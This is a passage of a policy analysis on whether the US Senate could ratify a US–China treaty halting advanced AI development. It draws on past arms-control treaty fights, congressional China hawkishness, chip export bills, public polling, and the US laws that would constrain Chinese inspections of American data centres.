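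Church's committee approved SALT II by only 9 to 6 in November, days after Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran. In December the Armed Services Committee voted 10 to 0, with seven members abstaining, to adopt a report that called the treaty contrary to national security as it stood. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan the same month. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the majority leader, Robert Byrd, to delay the debate, and it never resumed.

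Carter probably lacked the 67 votes to ratify SALT II even before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, though his party held 59 seats, counting one independent, three more than Democrats will have in 2027. The invasion made a vote for any agreement with Moscow very hard to defend at home, even though it had nothing to do with whether the Soviet Union would keep to the treaty's limits. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan during a Senate debate could do the same to a halt treaty, however good its inspections were. Both governments broadly observed SALT II's limits until 1986 without ratifying it, so a signed but unratified treaty can still have some effect.

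### The test ban defeat of 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions of any size. President Bill Clinton signed it in 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. The United States had not tested a weapon since 1992, so the treaty would have made its existing practice permanent. Jesse Helms, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider it for two years because he wanted Clinton to first submit the Kyoto climate agreement and changes to the ABM Treaty, both of which Helms hoped to defeat.

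In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter demanding hearings on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Byron Dorgan of North Dakota later threatened to obstruct other Senate business until the treaty got a vote. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, had meanwhile secured private commitments to vote against it from more than the 34 senators needed to defeat it. On 30 September the majority leader, Trent Lott, offered the Democrats a vote within two weeks, after 14 hours of debate. They accepted without a reliable count of their own.

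The rushed hearings went badly. On 3 October the *Washington Post* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. The treaty's supporters answered that tests too small to detect would have little military value, but opponents thought an experienced nuclear power could still learn from them.

On 7 October the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories testified about the programme of computer simulation and laboratory experiments that was replacing test explosions. Senators wanted to know whether it would keep the weapons reliable. John Browne of Los Alamos, Bruce Tarter of Livermore and Paul Robinson of Sandia would not guarantee that it would, explaining that the programme was years from completion and depended on steady funding. In a joint statement that week the directors gave it a good chance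 of success, but their testimony had already given a reason to vote no to senators who were looking for one. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty, while six former secretaries of defence opposed it. Richard Lugar, the Republican most associated with arms control, also opposed it.

Clinton then asked for a postponement, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting a delay. But changing the agreed timetable needed unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused. On 13 October the Senate defeated the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with Robert Byrd voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it.

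Some of those 62 senators opposed the treaty but wanted to avoid a formal defeat. A year of hearings might have won the treaty more votes, or at least prevented its rejection. But the bad schedule cannot explain all of the 19-vote gap, because many opponents objected to the permanent ban itself.

Senators would find expert testimony on a halt treaty harder to judge than testimony on a nuclear test ban. Nuclear scientists could draw on a thousand American tests to judge what would happen without testing, but no witness would have a comparable record on superintelligence. Senators could also find qualified people to testify on either side.

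### How a treaty can die without a vote

Once a president submits a treaty, it goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chair decides whether to hold hearings. If the committee approves it, the majority leader decides when the full Senate takes it up. A treaty does not expire when a Congress ends, so a reluctant chair or leader can leave it waiting indefinitely. President Harry Truman submitted the Genocide Convention in 1949, and the Senate did not consent to it until 1986.

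Clinton submitted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to the Senate in 1994. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it 19–0 in 2004 and 17–4 in 2007, but no majority leader scheduled a vote. In 2012, 34 Republicans declared that they would vote against it, and the committee's chair, John Kerry, gave up. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty by declaring their opposition, without using any floor time.

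A committee chair can also demand concessions before letting a treaty advance. In 1997, Helms let the Chemical Weapons Convention out of his committee, though he still opposed it, as part of a bargain in which Clinton agreed to fold independent foreign affairs agencies into the State Department.

From January 2027 Democrats will hold both posts, so a halt treaty should reach the floor more easily than the test ban did. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, did not run again in 2026. Chris Coons is listed next in the committee Democrats' joint statement on the May 2026 Beijing summit. Coons wrote the resolution on American primacy in AI, and if he becomes chair, he will decide which witnesses testify about giving up part of that primacy. Van Hollen is also on the committee.

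### The disability convention

Opponents can also defeat a treaty that requires almost nothing of the United States. The UN disability convention failed in the Senate in December 2012, although it drew on the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and its supporters said it would require no change to US law. George H. W. Bush, who had signed that act as president, supported the convention. Bob Dole, a disabled veteran and former Republican leader of the Senate, came to the floor in a wheelchair on the day of the vote to support it.

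Home-schooling groups had told senators that a UN committee could come between parents and their disabled children, although it could only make recommendations. In September, 36 Republican senators had signed a letter opposing any treaty vote in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Jerry Moran of Kansas, who had announced his support in May, voted no. Only eight Republicans voted yes, among them John Barrasso, later the party's second-ranking senator.

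Opponents of a halt treaty would have substantive objections, since Chinese officials would interview American researchers and approve American training runs. A campaign that could defeat a largely symbolic convention would find it far easier to defeat a treaty that allowed Chinese inspections.

### What separated success from failure

The Senate's votes on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and the test ban in 1999 come close to a controlled comparison. The president, majority leader, committee chair and balance of parties were the same, yet the convention won 26 more votes.

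The Chemical Weapons Convention had been negotiated under Reagan and George H. W. Bush, which made it easier for Republicans to support. The White House withdrew it in September 1996 because it lacked the votes, then returned with 28 negotiated conditions and the support of Bob Dole, who had opposed it as a presidential candidate. The Senate also faced a deadline, since the convention was due to take effect five days after the vote, with or without the United States. The armed forces gave up little, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons. By contrast, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have permanently ruled out nuclear testing, an option that the weapons laboratories valued, and the White House lost control of when the Senate voted on it.

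New START fits the same pattern. It left American forces close to what the Pentagon already planned, the Obama administration committed money to nuclear modernisation to win Republican votes, and senators had eight months to examine the text. Preparation improves a treaty's chances, but a crisis abroad can still defeat it, as happened with SALT II after months of hearings.

A president seeking a halt could copy some of this by including senior Republicans in negotiations from the start and giving the Senate a year for hearings. The agreement could also have a fixed date for taking effect, but the deadline would put less pressure on senators because a halt could hardly begin without the United States. A halt would also require the country to give up more than the treaties that passed. Those mostly limited weapons that the armed forces had little use for or could do without, while a halt would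 stop a technology that the Pentagon and much of American business want more of.

### A treaty on a commercial technology

Of the treaties in the table, only the Chemical Weapons Convention put private industry under regular international inspection. American chemical companies lobbied for it. They did not make chemical weapons, and they expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricted trade with countries outside it. AI companies would have no such reason to support a halt.

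The Senate has a mixed record on limits to profitable civilian technology. In 1988 it approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none. The protocol cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals gradually, and the largest manufacturers expected to sell the replacements. In September 2022 the Senate approved the protocol's Kigali Amendment, which phases down the refrigerants known as HFCs, by 69 votes to 27. But in July 1997, five months before governments finished the Kyoto agreement on greenhouse gases, senators voted 95 to none for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto agreement but never submitted it to the Senate.

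A halt that bound China as tightly as the United States would meet the first condition the Senate set for climate treaties in 1997, that developing countries also accept limits. It seems worse than the Kyoto Protocol on the second, that a treaty not seriously harm the US economy, because it would immediately stop the most advanced part of an industry. Senators accepted the economic cost of the Montreal Protocol when scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer and companies had substitutes to sell. Supporters of a halt have neither advantage yet, so they would have to persuade 67 senators to accept large, immediate losses to avoid a disaster that has not happened.

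## What does it cost a politician to look soft on China?

If senators voted for a halt treaty, their opponents would remind voters that they had backed an agreement with the Chinese government. Many members of Congress are China hawks, who favour confronting China and distrust agreements with it. Members of both parties fear being called soft on China and use the charge against each other. It is much less clear whether voters act on it.

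### How hawkishness works in Congress

Few subjects unite the two parties as reliably as China. In January 2023 the House of Representatives voted 365 to 65 to create a Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. A month later, after a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the country, the House condemned China by 419 votes to none. In March 2024 it voted 352 to 65 for a bill requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market.

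The select committee cannot send bills to the House floor, but it holds hearings, questions companies and publishes reports that other committees can turn into legislation. On 16 April 2026 it held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution testified that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence. If Chan is right, Chinese leaders would give up less in a halt than a committee worried about a race might assume, and they might be more willing to sign a treaty. A hawk could reply that China would then be giving up something it never wanted in return for something the United States values a great deal.

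Both Democrats and Republicans take part in this work. On 13 November 2026, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, jointly published the committee's *Rigging The Game* (2026), which blames Chinese state planning for the decline of four American industries, including semiconductors. The committee will lapse in January 2027 unless the new House, with its Democratic majority, renews it. Moolenaar called for renewal in a committee statement six days after the midterms, citing competition with China over AI.

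On 20 November Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the Homeland Security Committee, published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After a seven-month investigation, their staff found that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as American ones. The chairs compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

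The chairs, Moolenaar and Garbarino, argue that nobody can still assume China is six months behind, at least in cybersecurity. A supporter of a halt could use the same finding, because the smaller the American lead, the less the United States gives up by stopping when China does. The chairs draw the opposite conclusion, and their first recommendation is to build a competitive American alternative. Their accusation of theft would also come up in any treaty hearing as a reason to doubt Chinese promises.

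### The fate of the chip and decoupling bills

Hawks have focused their AI efforts mostly on chips. In 2025 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. That September David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to drop it (Akin Gump, *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, 2025). The Senate passed it anyway, as part of the annual defence bill (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Microsoft supported the measure, while Nvidia and the chip industry's trade association opposed it (Nextgov/FCW, *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025). House and Senate negotiators then left it out of the final text but kept limits on American investment in Chinese technology, according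 to MeriTalk.

Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act without any member having to cast a recorded vote against it. The president's adviser and a large company prevailed in private negotiations over a very long bill, where a member who took the softer position ran little risk of blame. A halt treaty would need 67 senators to vote for it in public, so its supporters could not avoid blame in the same way.

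The hawks did get the act's main ideas into the administration's January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks. In 2026 they came back with three more bills, versions of which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved with support from both parties. By July the three were heading for the Senate's defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval they needed to be included in the final text (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The table compares them with an older and broader bill from Josh Hawley.

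| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Leaders had agreed to put it in the defence bill; not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sold abroad | The same |
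| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules | The same |
| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act | Ban trade in AI technology with China and joint AI research with Chinese organisations | Not law |

The defence bill is a good vehicle for chip measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A member who dislikes one of the measures has to accept it or vote against the whole bill, including soldiers' pay. Banks has also made his bill easy for Republicans to support. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it as reinforcing Trump's own restrictions, so a Republican can vote for it without accusing the president of weakness, even though it would stop Trump from approving Blackwell sales for a year and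 a half.

Democrats have been as keen. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backs all three bills, and Banks called the December hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the most bipartisan he had ever attended. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. His admission strengthened the case for the Chip Security Act, but the smuggling would also hurt a halt treaty, since smuggled chips are the least likely to appear on a Chinese register.

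The Chip Security Act could conceivably help to verify a halt by getting companies and officials used to tracking chips. It would help only in part, because the bill covers exported chips and treaty inspectors would also need to know about those in American data centres. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version the House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, so the department need not require inspections at all. If it does, the bill specifies only "periodic" ones, which would give a smuggler time to move the chips. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the complaint fits ordinary practice in nuclear inspection, where surprise matters.

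Hawley proposed his decoupling bill in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American investors with a cheap and capable model. The bill had evidently not become law by late November 2026, when Moolenaar and Garbarino were still advising companies on Chinese models that the bill would have kept out of the country. Hawley's worry about losing control of AI has not made him more willing to negotiate with China, so persuading Republicans of the danger will not necessarily win their votes for a treaty.

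### Two attacks on dealing with Beijing

On 29 April 2026 Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol with AI scientists from the US and China, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Sanders called for cooperation to prevent a "cataclysmic development". Before the event, Treasury Secretary Bessent criticised him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". According to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, Sanders was then the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on AI risk.

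A few weeks later, Bessent described on television the administration's own plans for AI talks with China. His aim of keeping advanced models away from terrorists and other non-state groups was far narrower than Sanders's, but he no longer objected to discussing AI rules with the Chinese. By late September, some Democratic senators were asking Trump for a formal agreement. Bessent's attack did Sanders no obvious harm, but Sanders is a poor test because Vermont re-elected him in 2024 and he does not face voters again until 2030.

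The other case is Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. As Trump arrived, nine Democratic senators, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, warned him against "another photo op while folding to Xi", in a statement from Senator Jack Reed's office. In the House, the Select Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the administration had not consulted Congress or explained what it might concede. After the summit, the Senate Foreign Relations Democrats said Trump had failed to advance any objective important to Americans. Linda Sánchez, a Democratic representative from California, said China was playing chess while Trump was playing checkers, according to her office.

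Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, had already mocked the result of Trump and Xi's October 2025 meeting in South Korea, writing "Art of the Deal this was not" in the Senate Foreign Relations Democrats' *Ranking Member Shaheen Statement on President Trump’s Meeting with President Xi*.

The Democrats were more careful about AI itself. In May the committee's ten Democratic senators said in a statement that talks on keeping advanced models from non-state groups could be useful, provided they did not lead to weaker controls on technology, according to Traders Union's *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats criticize Trump-Xi summit over Taiwan, trade and AI*. They objected more strongly to the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Chris Van Hollen signed that statement and four months later led the call for a formal AI agreement,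 so a Democrat can attack Trump's diplomacy as weak and still want a deal. But if Trump negotiated a halt, senators who have accused him of giving in to Xi would have to explain why this concession was different.

Republicans gave the same summit a gentler reception. A week before it, Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, led a group of senators to Beijing to press for calmer relations (Particle.news' *U.S. Senators Press De‑Escalation in Beijing Ahead of Trump–Xi Summit*). During the trip Trump told Fox News that arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island China claims, were a "very good negotiating chip". Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned that bargaining with those sales would be a grave miscalculation. But Harding also advised against overreacting to Trump's remarks and concluded that the United States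 had won useful trade deals without compromising its security. Harding's view is only indirect evidence of what Republican lawmakers thought. By contrast, in February 2023 many Republicans called President Joe Biden weak for letting the Chinese balloon cross the country before shooting it down. Whether a president is called soft on China seems to depend heavily on which party holds the White House.

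### Should Washington talk to Beijing about AI at all?

The summit also prompted a small debate over whether to hold AI talks at all, and party mattered less in this debate. Semafor asked three senators about the talks in May. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them and hoped they would set parameters through "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, saw no path to an agreement at that point. He doubted China was a trustworthy partner and expected the talks to lead to theft of intellectual property.

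Lankford was endorsing his own president's policy, which is easy, and setting parameters falls far short of a halt. Blumenthal's answer is more troubling for supporters of a treaty. He already takes the danger seriously, as his testing bill with Hawley shows, and should be among the easiest votes to win, but he objects to China. Better inspections might meet part of his objection, though he would also expect secrets to leak during them.

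### Do voters punish softness?

Americans have become friendlier to China while Congress has been tightening the rules. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, from 10 to 21 July 2026, 57 per cent of respondents said the United States should undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40 per cent said it should actively work to limit the growth of China's power. Respondents gave China an average rating of 39 on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), up from 26 in 2024, according to Kafura (2026), *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*. The share who saw China's territorial ambitions as a critical threat fell from 52 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent.

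Among Republicans who identify with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, 63 per cent want to limit China's power, while 57 per cent of other Republicans prefer cooperation. MAGA supporters make up 61 per cent of Republicans in the survey, so at most about 55 per cent of all Republicans (0.61 × 63 + 0.39 × 43) want to limit China's power. A Republican senator is probably more at risk for looking soft on China in a primary, where the most committed supporters tend to turn out, than in a general election. But those supporters have stayed with Trump as he has moved towards engagement, so his endorsement of a deal might protect a Republican who voted for it.

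On technology the public is more hawkish. The Ronald Reagan Institute, which favours a strong military, ran a poll in the days after the midterms. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that 57 per cent wanted tight federal limits on selling China the best American AI chips and 36 per cent opposed them. On a separate question, 64 per cent wanted chip trade policy to give priority to keeping China from a military advantage in AI, while 24 per cent preferred to let American firms sell abroad. Banks told a defence forum that over 60 per cent opposed sending China the best chips, which fits the second figure better than the first. Seven in ten also thought it important for the American military to defend Taiwan, according to the Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026).

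These answers are compatible with the Chicago Council's, since a person can want friendlier relations with China and still not want to sell it the best chips. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* points to a harder problem for a halt. RAND, a policy research organisation, asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how much American dominance in AI matters to the national interest, and most put it near the top. The ratings tended to rise with age, and older Americans are more likely to vote. None of these questions measures support for an agreement with China to limit AI. "Friendly cooperation" is much vaguer than allowing a Chinese inspector into an American data centre, and answers to a question about a halt would probably depend a good deal on its wording.

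There is little evidence that China has decided elections. Pete Hoekstra, a Republican, ran for the Senate in Michigan in 2012 with a Super Bowl advertisement accusing the Democrat, Debbie Stabenow, of sending American jobs to China, and lost by about 20 points. Trump's campaign called his opponent "Beijing Biden" in 2020, and Trump lost. Tim Ryan, a Democrat, made China the enemy in his 2022 race for an Ohio Senate seat and also lost. These candidates might have lost by more without the attacks, so their defeats prove little, but they hardly suggest that China is a winning issue. The economist David Autor and his colleagues found that places harder hit by Chinese imports moved further towards Trump in 2016, but that finding concerns lost factory jobs, which voters felt directly, rather than senators' votes on an agreement.

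The Reagan Foundation notes that the foreign issues in the 2026 campaigns were the war in Iran and relations with Israel. It is hard to name a senator who lost a seat over a vote on China. A treaty vote may be different, because it gives opponents a single act to campaign against. In 1978 Frank Church of Idaho helped steer the Panama Canal treaties through the Senate. His opponents held them against him, and in 1980 he lost by fewer than 5,000 votes. Ronald Reagan won Idaho by a landslide the same day and Democrats lost 12 Senate seats, so Church might have lost anyway. But a few thousand voters still angry about the canal would have been enough to decide a race that close.

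## Which US laws already restrict cooperation with China?

Congress has also passed laws that reflect its distrust of China. No statute forbids a president from negotiating with China about AI, and the few laws that restrict talks apply only to particular agencies. Many more laws restrict what Americans may show, sell or teach to Chinese citizens. Diplomats can therefore negotiate at length without breaking the law, but the inspections in a halt treaty would immediately conflict with several of these restrictions.

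### Laws that limit talks

The main restriction is the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds the science agencies. It is a rider, a condition attached to a spending act, and Congress has renewed it every year since 2011. The 2026 text (Congressional Record, 2026) still bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using the act's money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with a Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically authorises it. Because the ban covers only bilateral work, both agencies may attend multilateral meetings where Chinese officials are present.

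The one exception requires NASA or OSTP to certify, after consulting the FBI, that an activity poses no risk of passing on information with national or economic security implications and will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has directly linked to human rights violations. The agency must send the certification to the House and Senate appropriations committees 30 days beforehand, with the agenda and the names of the main participants. A meeting on AI research could hardly pose "no risk" of this kind, so officials might be unable to certify it honestly.

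In May 2011 John Holdren, Barack Obama's science adviser and the head of OSTP, met Chinese officials despite the rider. The Justice Department advised that Congress could not stop a president from choosing who conducts diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that OSTP had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. No court settled the dispute, but Congress cut OSTP's budget by about a third for the following year. A president who defied the rider to hold AI talks might have the better constitutional argument, but Congress could still cut the funding.

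Congress could lift the ban by leaving the rider out of the next spending act, but a pending bill for 2027 repeats it word for word. Agencies are running on a stopgap law, which the House cleared on 1 September (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Stopgaps normally continue the previous year's conditions, so the rider presumably still applies. The stopgap expires on 11 December, and Senator Mike Rounds expects another to last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The new Democratic majorities would then write the full-year act. They are unlikely to drop the rider, since Democrats kept it when they last controlled both houses.

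The 2026 act also bars the agencies it funds from spending any money to implement the Arms Trade Treaty, a UN agreement on conventional weapons sales that the Obama administration signed in 2013, until the Senate approves the treaty. Opponents of a halt could copy this provision. Because the act funds the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, Congress could use the same wording to stop Commerce from carrying out a halt that a president had signed but the Senate had not approved.

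The defence authorisation act for 2000 bars the Pentagon from any contact with the Chinese military that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to a dozen subjects, including nuclear operations, surveillance and the Pentagon's laboratories. It exempts only search and rescue and humanitarian work. American and Chinese officers could discuss the principle that humans should make military decisions, but an American officer who explained how a particular targeting system worked would probably break this law.

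### What the Treasury avoids

Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the AI talks with China. In mid-September he said the United States was open to discussing AI risks that both countries share (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). Days later he held talks on trade and AI to prepare for the Washington summit (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). By November he was describing a dialogue in which the two governments would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

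Treasury officials can do all this without a Wolf Amendment certificate because a different act funds their department. The law on military contacts doesn't apply to them either, nor does the 2026 act's requirement that Commerce, NASA and the National Science Foundation report official travel to China every quarter. The White House may not have considered any of this, since Bessent was already leading the trade negotiations and could add AI to them.

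Having the Treasury lead is less convenient once the talks become technical. The government's main centre for testing AI models is in the Commerce Department, whose staff may meet Chinese officials but must report their trips. OSTP staff who joined a bilateral session would need the certificate. Treasury leadership also doesn't exempt the talks from the laws on technology. Export controls do not cover published information, so officials can freely share testing methods that are already public. But a lawyer would need to review an unpublished test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon before officials shared it.

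### The science agreement

The US–China Science and Technology Agreement probably does not cover joint work on verifying an AI treaty. The two governments signed it in 1979, let it lapse in August 2024, and renewed it that December for five years with a narrower scope. It now covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI. The new version also adds protections for researchers and rules on sharing data.

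The agreement does not prohibit anything outside its scope. American and Chinese agencies that wanted to develop seals for AI chips together would need a separate agreement, which the two governments could sign without amending the old one.

### Laws that limit sharing technology

Export controls are the largest obstacle to inspections. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department requires licences to export listed goods, software and technology. "Technology" means the know-how needed to develop, produce or use a product. The department treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Its regulations define release to include a conversation or a "visual or other inspection" that reveals the technology.

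Letting a Chinese inspector walk through a data centre need not count as an export, because seeing a rack of chips does not necessarily teach anyone how to make or run them. Explaining the cooling design or showing the inspector the training code may well count as one. When Commerce restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports (releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States) from the new licence requirement, partly so that American firms could keep their Chinese engineers. That exemption would do little to help inspectors verify a halt, because anything they sent to Beijing would be an ordinary export. Older controls on chipmaking technology also still apply to Chinese citizens in the United States. The department can tighten the rules quickly, as it did in 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

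The Commerce Department can also loosen export controls without a vote in Congress. Officials from the Defense, State and Energy Departments normally review licence applications, and any of them can take a disagreement to a higher level. Commerce can write standing exceptions, as it has for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons inspectorate. These exceptions let exporters send equipment for official inspections without a licence. An exception for Chinese government employees would be much harder to defend to the Pentagon, because those two serve international organisations.

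Congress suspended licences for exports of military equipment to China after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The president can end the suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest. The suspension would affect a halt only if inspectors examined models or hardware that a company had built specially for the armed forces.

The defence authorisation act for 2026 wrote into statute the limits on investment in Chinese technology that the Treasury had previously imposed by regulation, and gave the department until March 2027 to issue new rules. Under the existing rules, Americans may not invest in a Chinese developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and must report investments in some smaller projects. The rules also cover joint ventures, so they could forbid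 American and Chinese firms from setting up a company to design advanced chips that record their own use, even if the chips were intended to help enforce a halt. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, could allow such a venture by granting it a national interest exemption.

Research security rules would affect the scientists both governments would need to develop better inspection methods. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on projects with flagged Chinese institutions and their employees, according to Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026). The White House budget office has proposed a broader rule that would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to every scientist who receives federal money. The proposal drew nearly half a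 million public comments, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relies on the *Washington Post*. About 88 per cent of a sample of 50,000 comments were negative. Congress used the stopgap law to delay the rule from October to December.

The budget office could withdraw such a rule as easily as it proposed it, though the process would take months. Until then, an American cryptographer with a federal grant would have to give up the grant to work with colleagues in Beijing on ways to prove how much computation a chip had done.

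More restrictions are coming in the defence bill for 2027. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Star reported in August that AI was among the main subjects of the China provisions, along with Taiwan and supply chains (*China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill*, 2026). Congressional leaders have agreed to add measures on chip sales and tracking, but these would not stop an inspector from entering a building.

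### A Chinese inspector in a Texas data centre

Suppose the United States and China try one inspection before signing a treaty. A company in Texas agrees to admit an American and a Chinese inspector to a data centre with 50,000 AI chips. The Chinese inspector, a civilian official, compares serial numbers with the company's list, reads the power meters, and checks the records of recent training runs for any that passed 10^24 FLOP. The inspector then sends a report to Beijing.

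| Law | What it would touch | Who could clear the way |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration law | The inspector's entry to the country | The State Department, by issuing an official visa |
| Export controls | Training records that reveal controlled technology, and the report to Beijing | The Commerce Department, by a licence or a new exception |
| Tiananmen sanctions and arms export rules | Models or hardware built for the armed forces | The president, by a report to Congress, and the State Department, by a licence |
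| Trade Secrets Act | American officials who pass on the company's secrets | The company, by consenting, or Congress |
| Wolf Amendment | The visit, if OSTP arranges it or NASA uses the building | NASA or OSTP, by a certificate, or Congress |
| Law on military contacts | A visit that the Pentagon hosts for a Chinese officer | Congress, if the Defense Secretary sees a risk |
| Secrecy rules | Classified work in the building | The president, except for some nuclear information that Congress protects by statute |
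| Investment and research rules | Nothing, unless the visit involves a joint company or scientists with federal grants | The Treasury, or the agency that pays the grant |

The Wolf Amendment could restrict Chinese inspections of some commercial data centres. One clause forbids spending any money from the appropriations act that contains it on hosting official Chinese visitors at facilities "belonging to or utilized by NASA". NASA rents computing from commercial cloud companies, so a privately owned data centre might count. The same act also funds the Commerce Department and the FBI, so an FBI agent who escorted a Chinese inspector through such a building could be spending money unlawfully. The simplest solution would be to choose a data centre that NASA does not use.

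Most of the other obstacles are within the president's control. If the company was willing and the building held no military work, a determined administration could probably arrange this visit in a few months without going to Congress. But none of these laws obliges an owner to admit a Chinese official, so the government would need implementing legislation to inspect an unwilling company. It would also need legislation to protect American officials who handed over trade secrets without the owner's consent.

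### What the law did for Soviet inspectors

The INF Treaty itself dealt with many of these questions. The two governments exchanged lists of inspectors in advance, and each could object to people on the other's list. The treaty required both governments to issue visas valid for at least two years, and an annex gave inspectors much of the immunity that diplomats enjoy. Because the Senate had consented to the treaty, these promises had the same rank as a federal statute. A political commitment covering a trial visit to Texas would not have that rank, so officials would have to obtain each permission separately under existing law.

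The Pentagon set up an On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, before the Senate had voted on the INF Treaty, to escort Soviet teams and run American inspections in the Soviet Union. One of its deputy directors came from the FBI and handled counterintelligence. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors could live near the Hercules rocket plant in Magna, Utah, and monitor its gates around the clock. Hercules was a private company, but it depended on missile contracts, so the Pentagon could easily obtain its cooperation. The Pentagon has less leverage over AI companies, which earn most of their revenue from other customers.

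The Soviet inspectors also learned less than a Chinese inspector would, because they stayed outside the gates and had no right to see how Hercules made its rocket motors. Inspectors could likewise stay outside a data centre and measure its electricity supply, which would avoid most of the export control problem. But power use alone would not reliably distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary work for customers, so the draft by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors to approve training runs individually.

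The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for private industry. It lets American officials seek a warrant when an owner refuses entry and requires them to protect confidential business information. Congress also required samples from American sites to stay in the United States for analysis. A halt statute could treat training records similarly by letting a Chinese inspector read them on the company's premises without taking copies, though the inspector would still remember what was in them.

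## How hard would it be to reverse the policy of winning the AI race?

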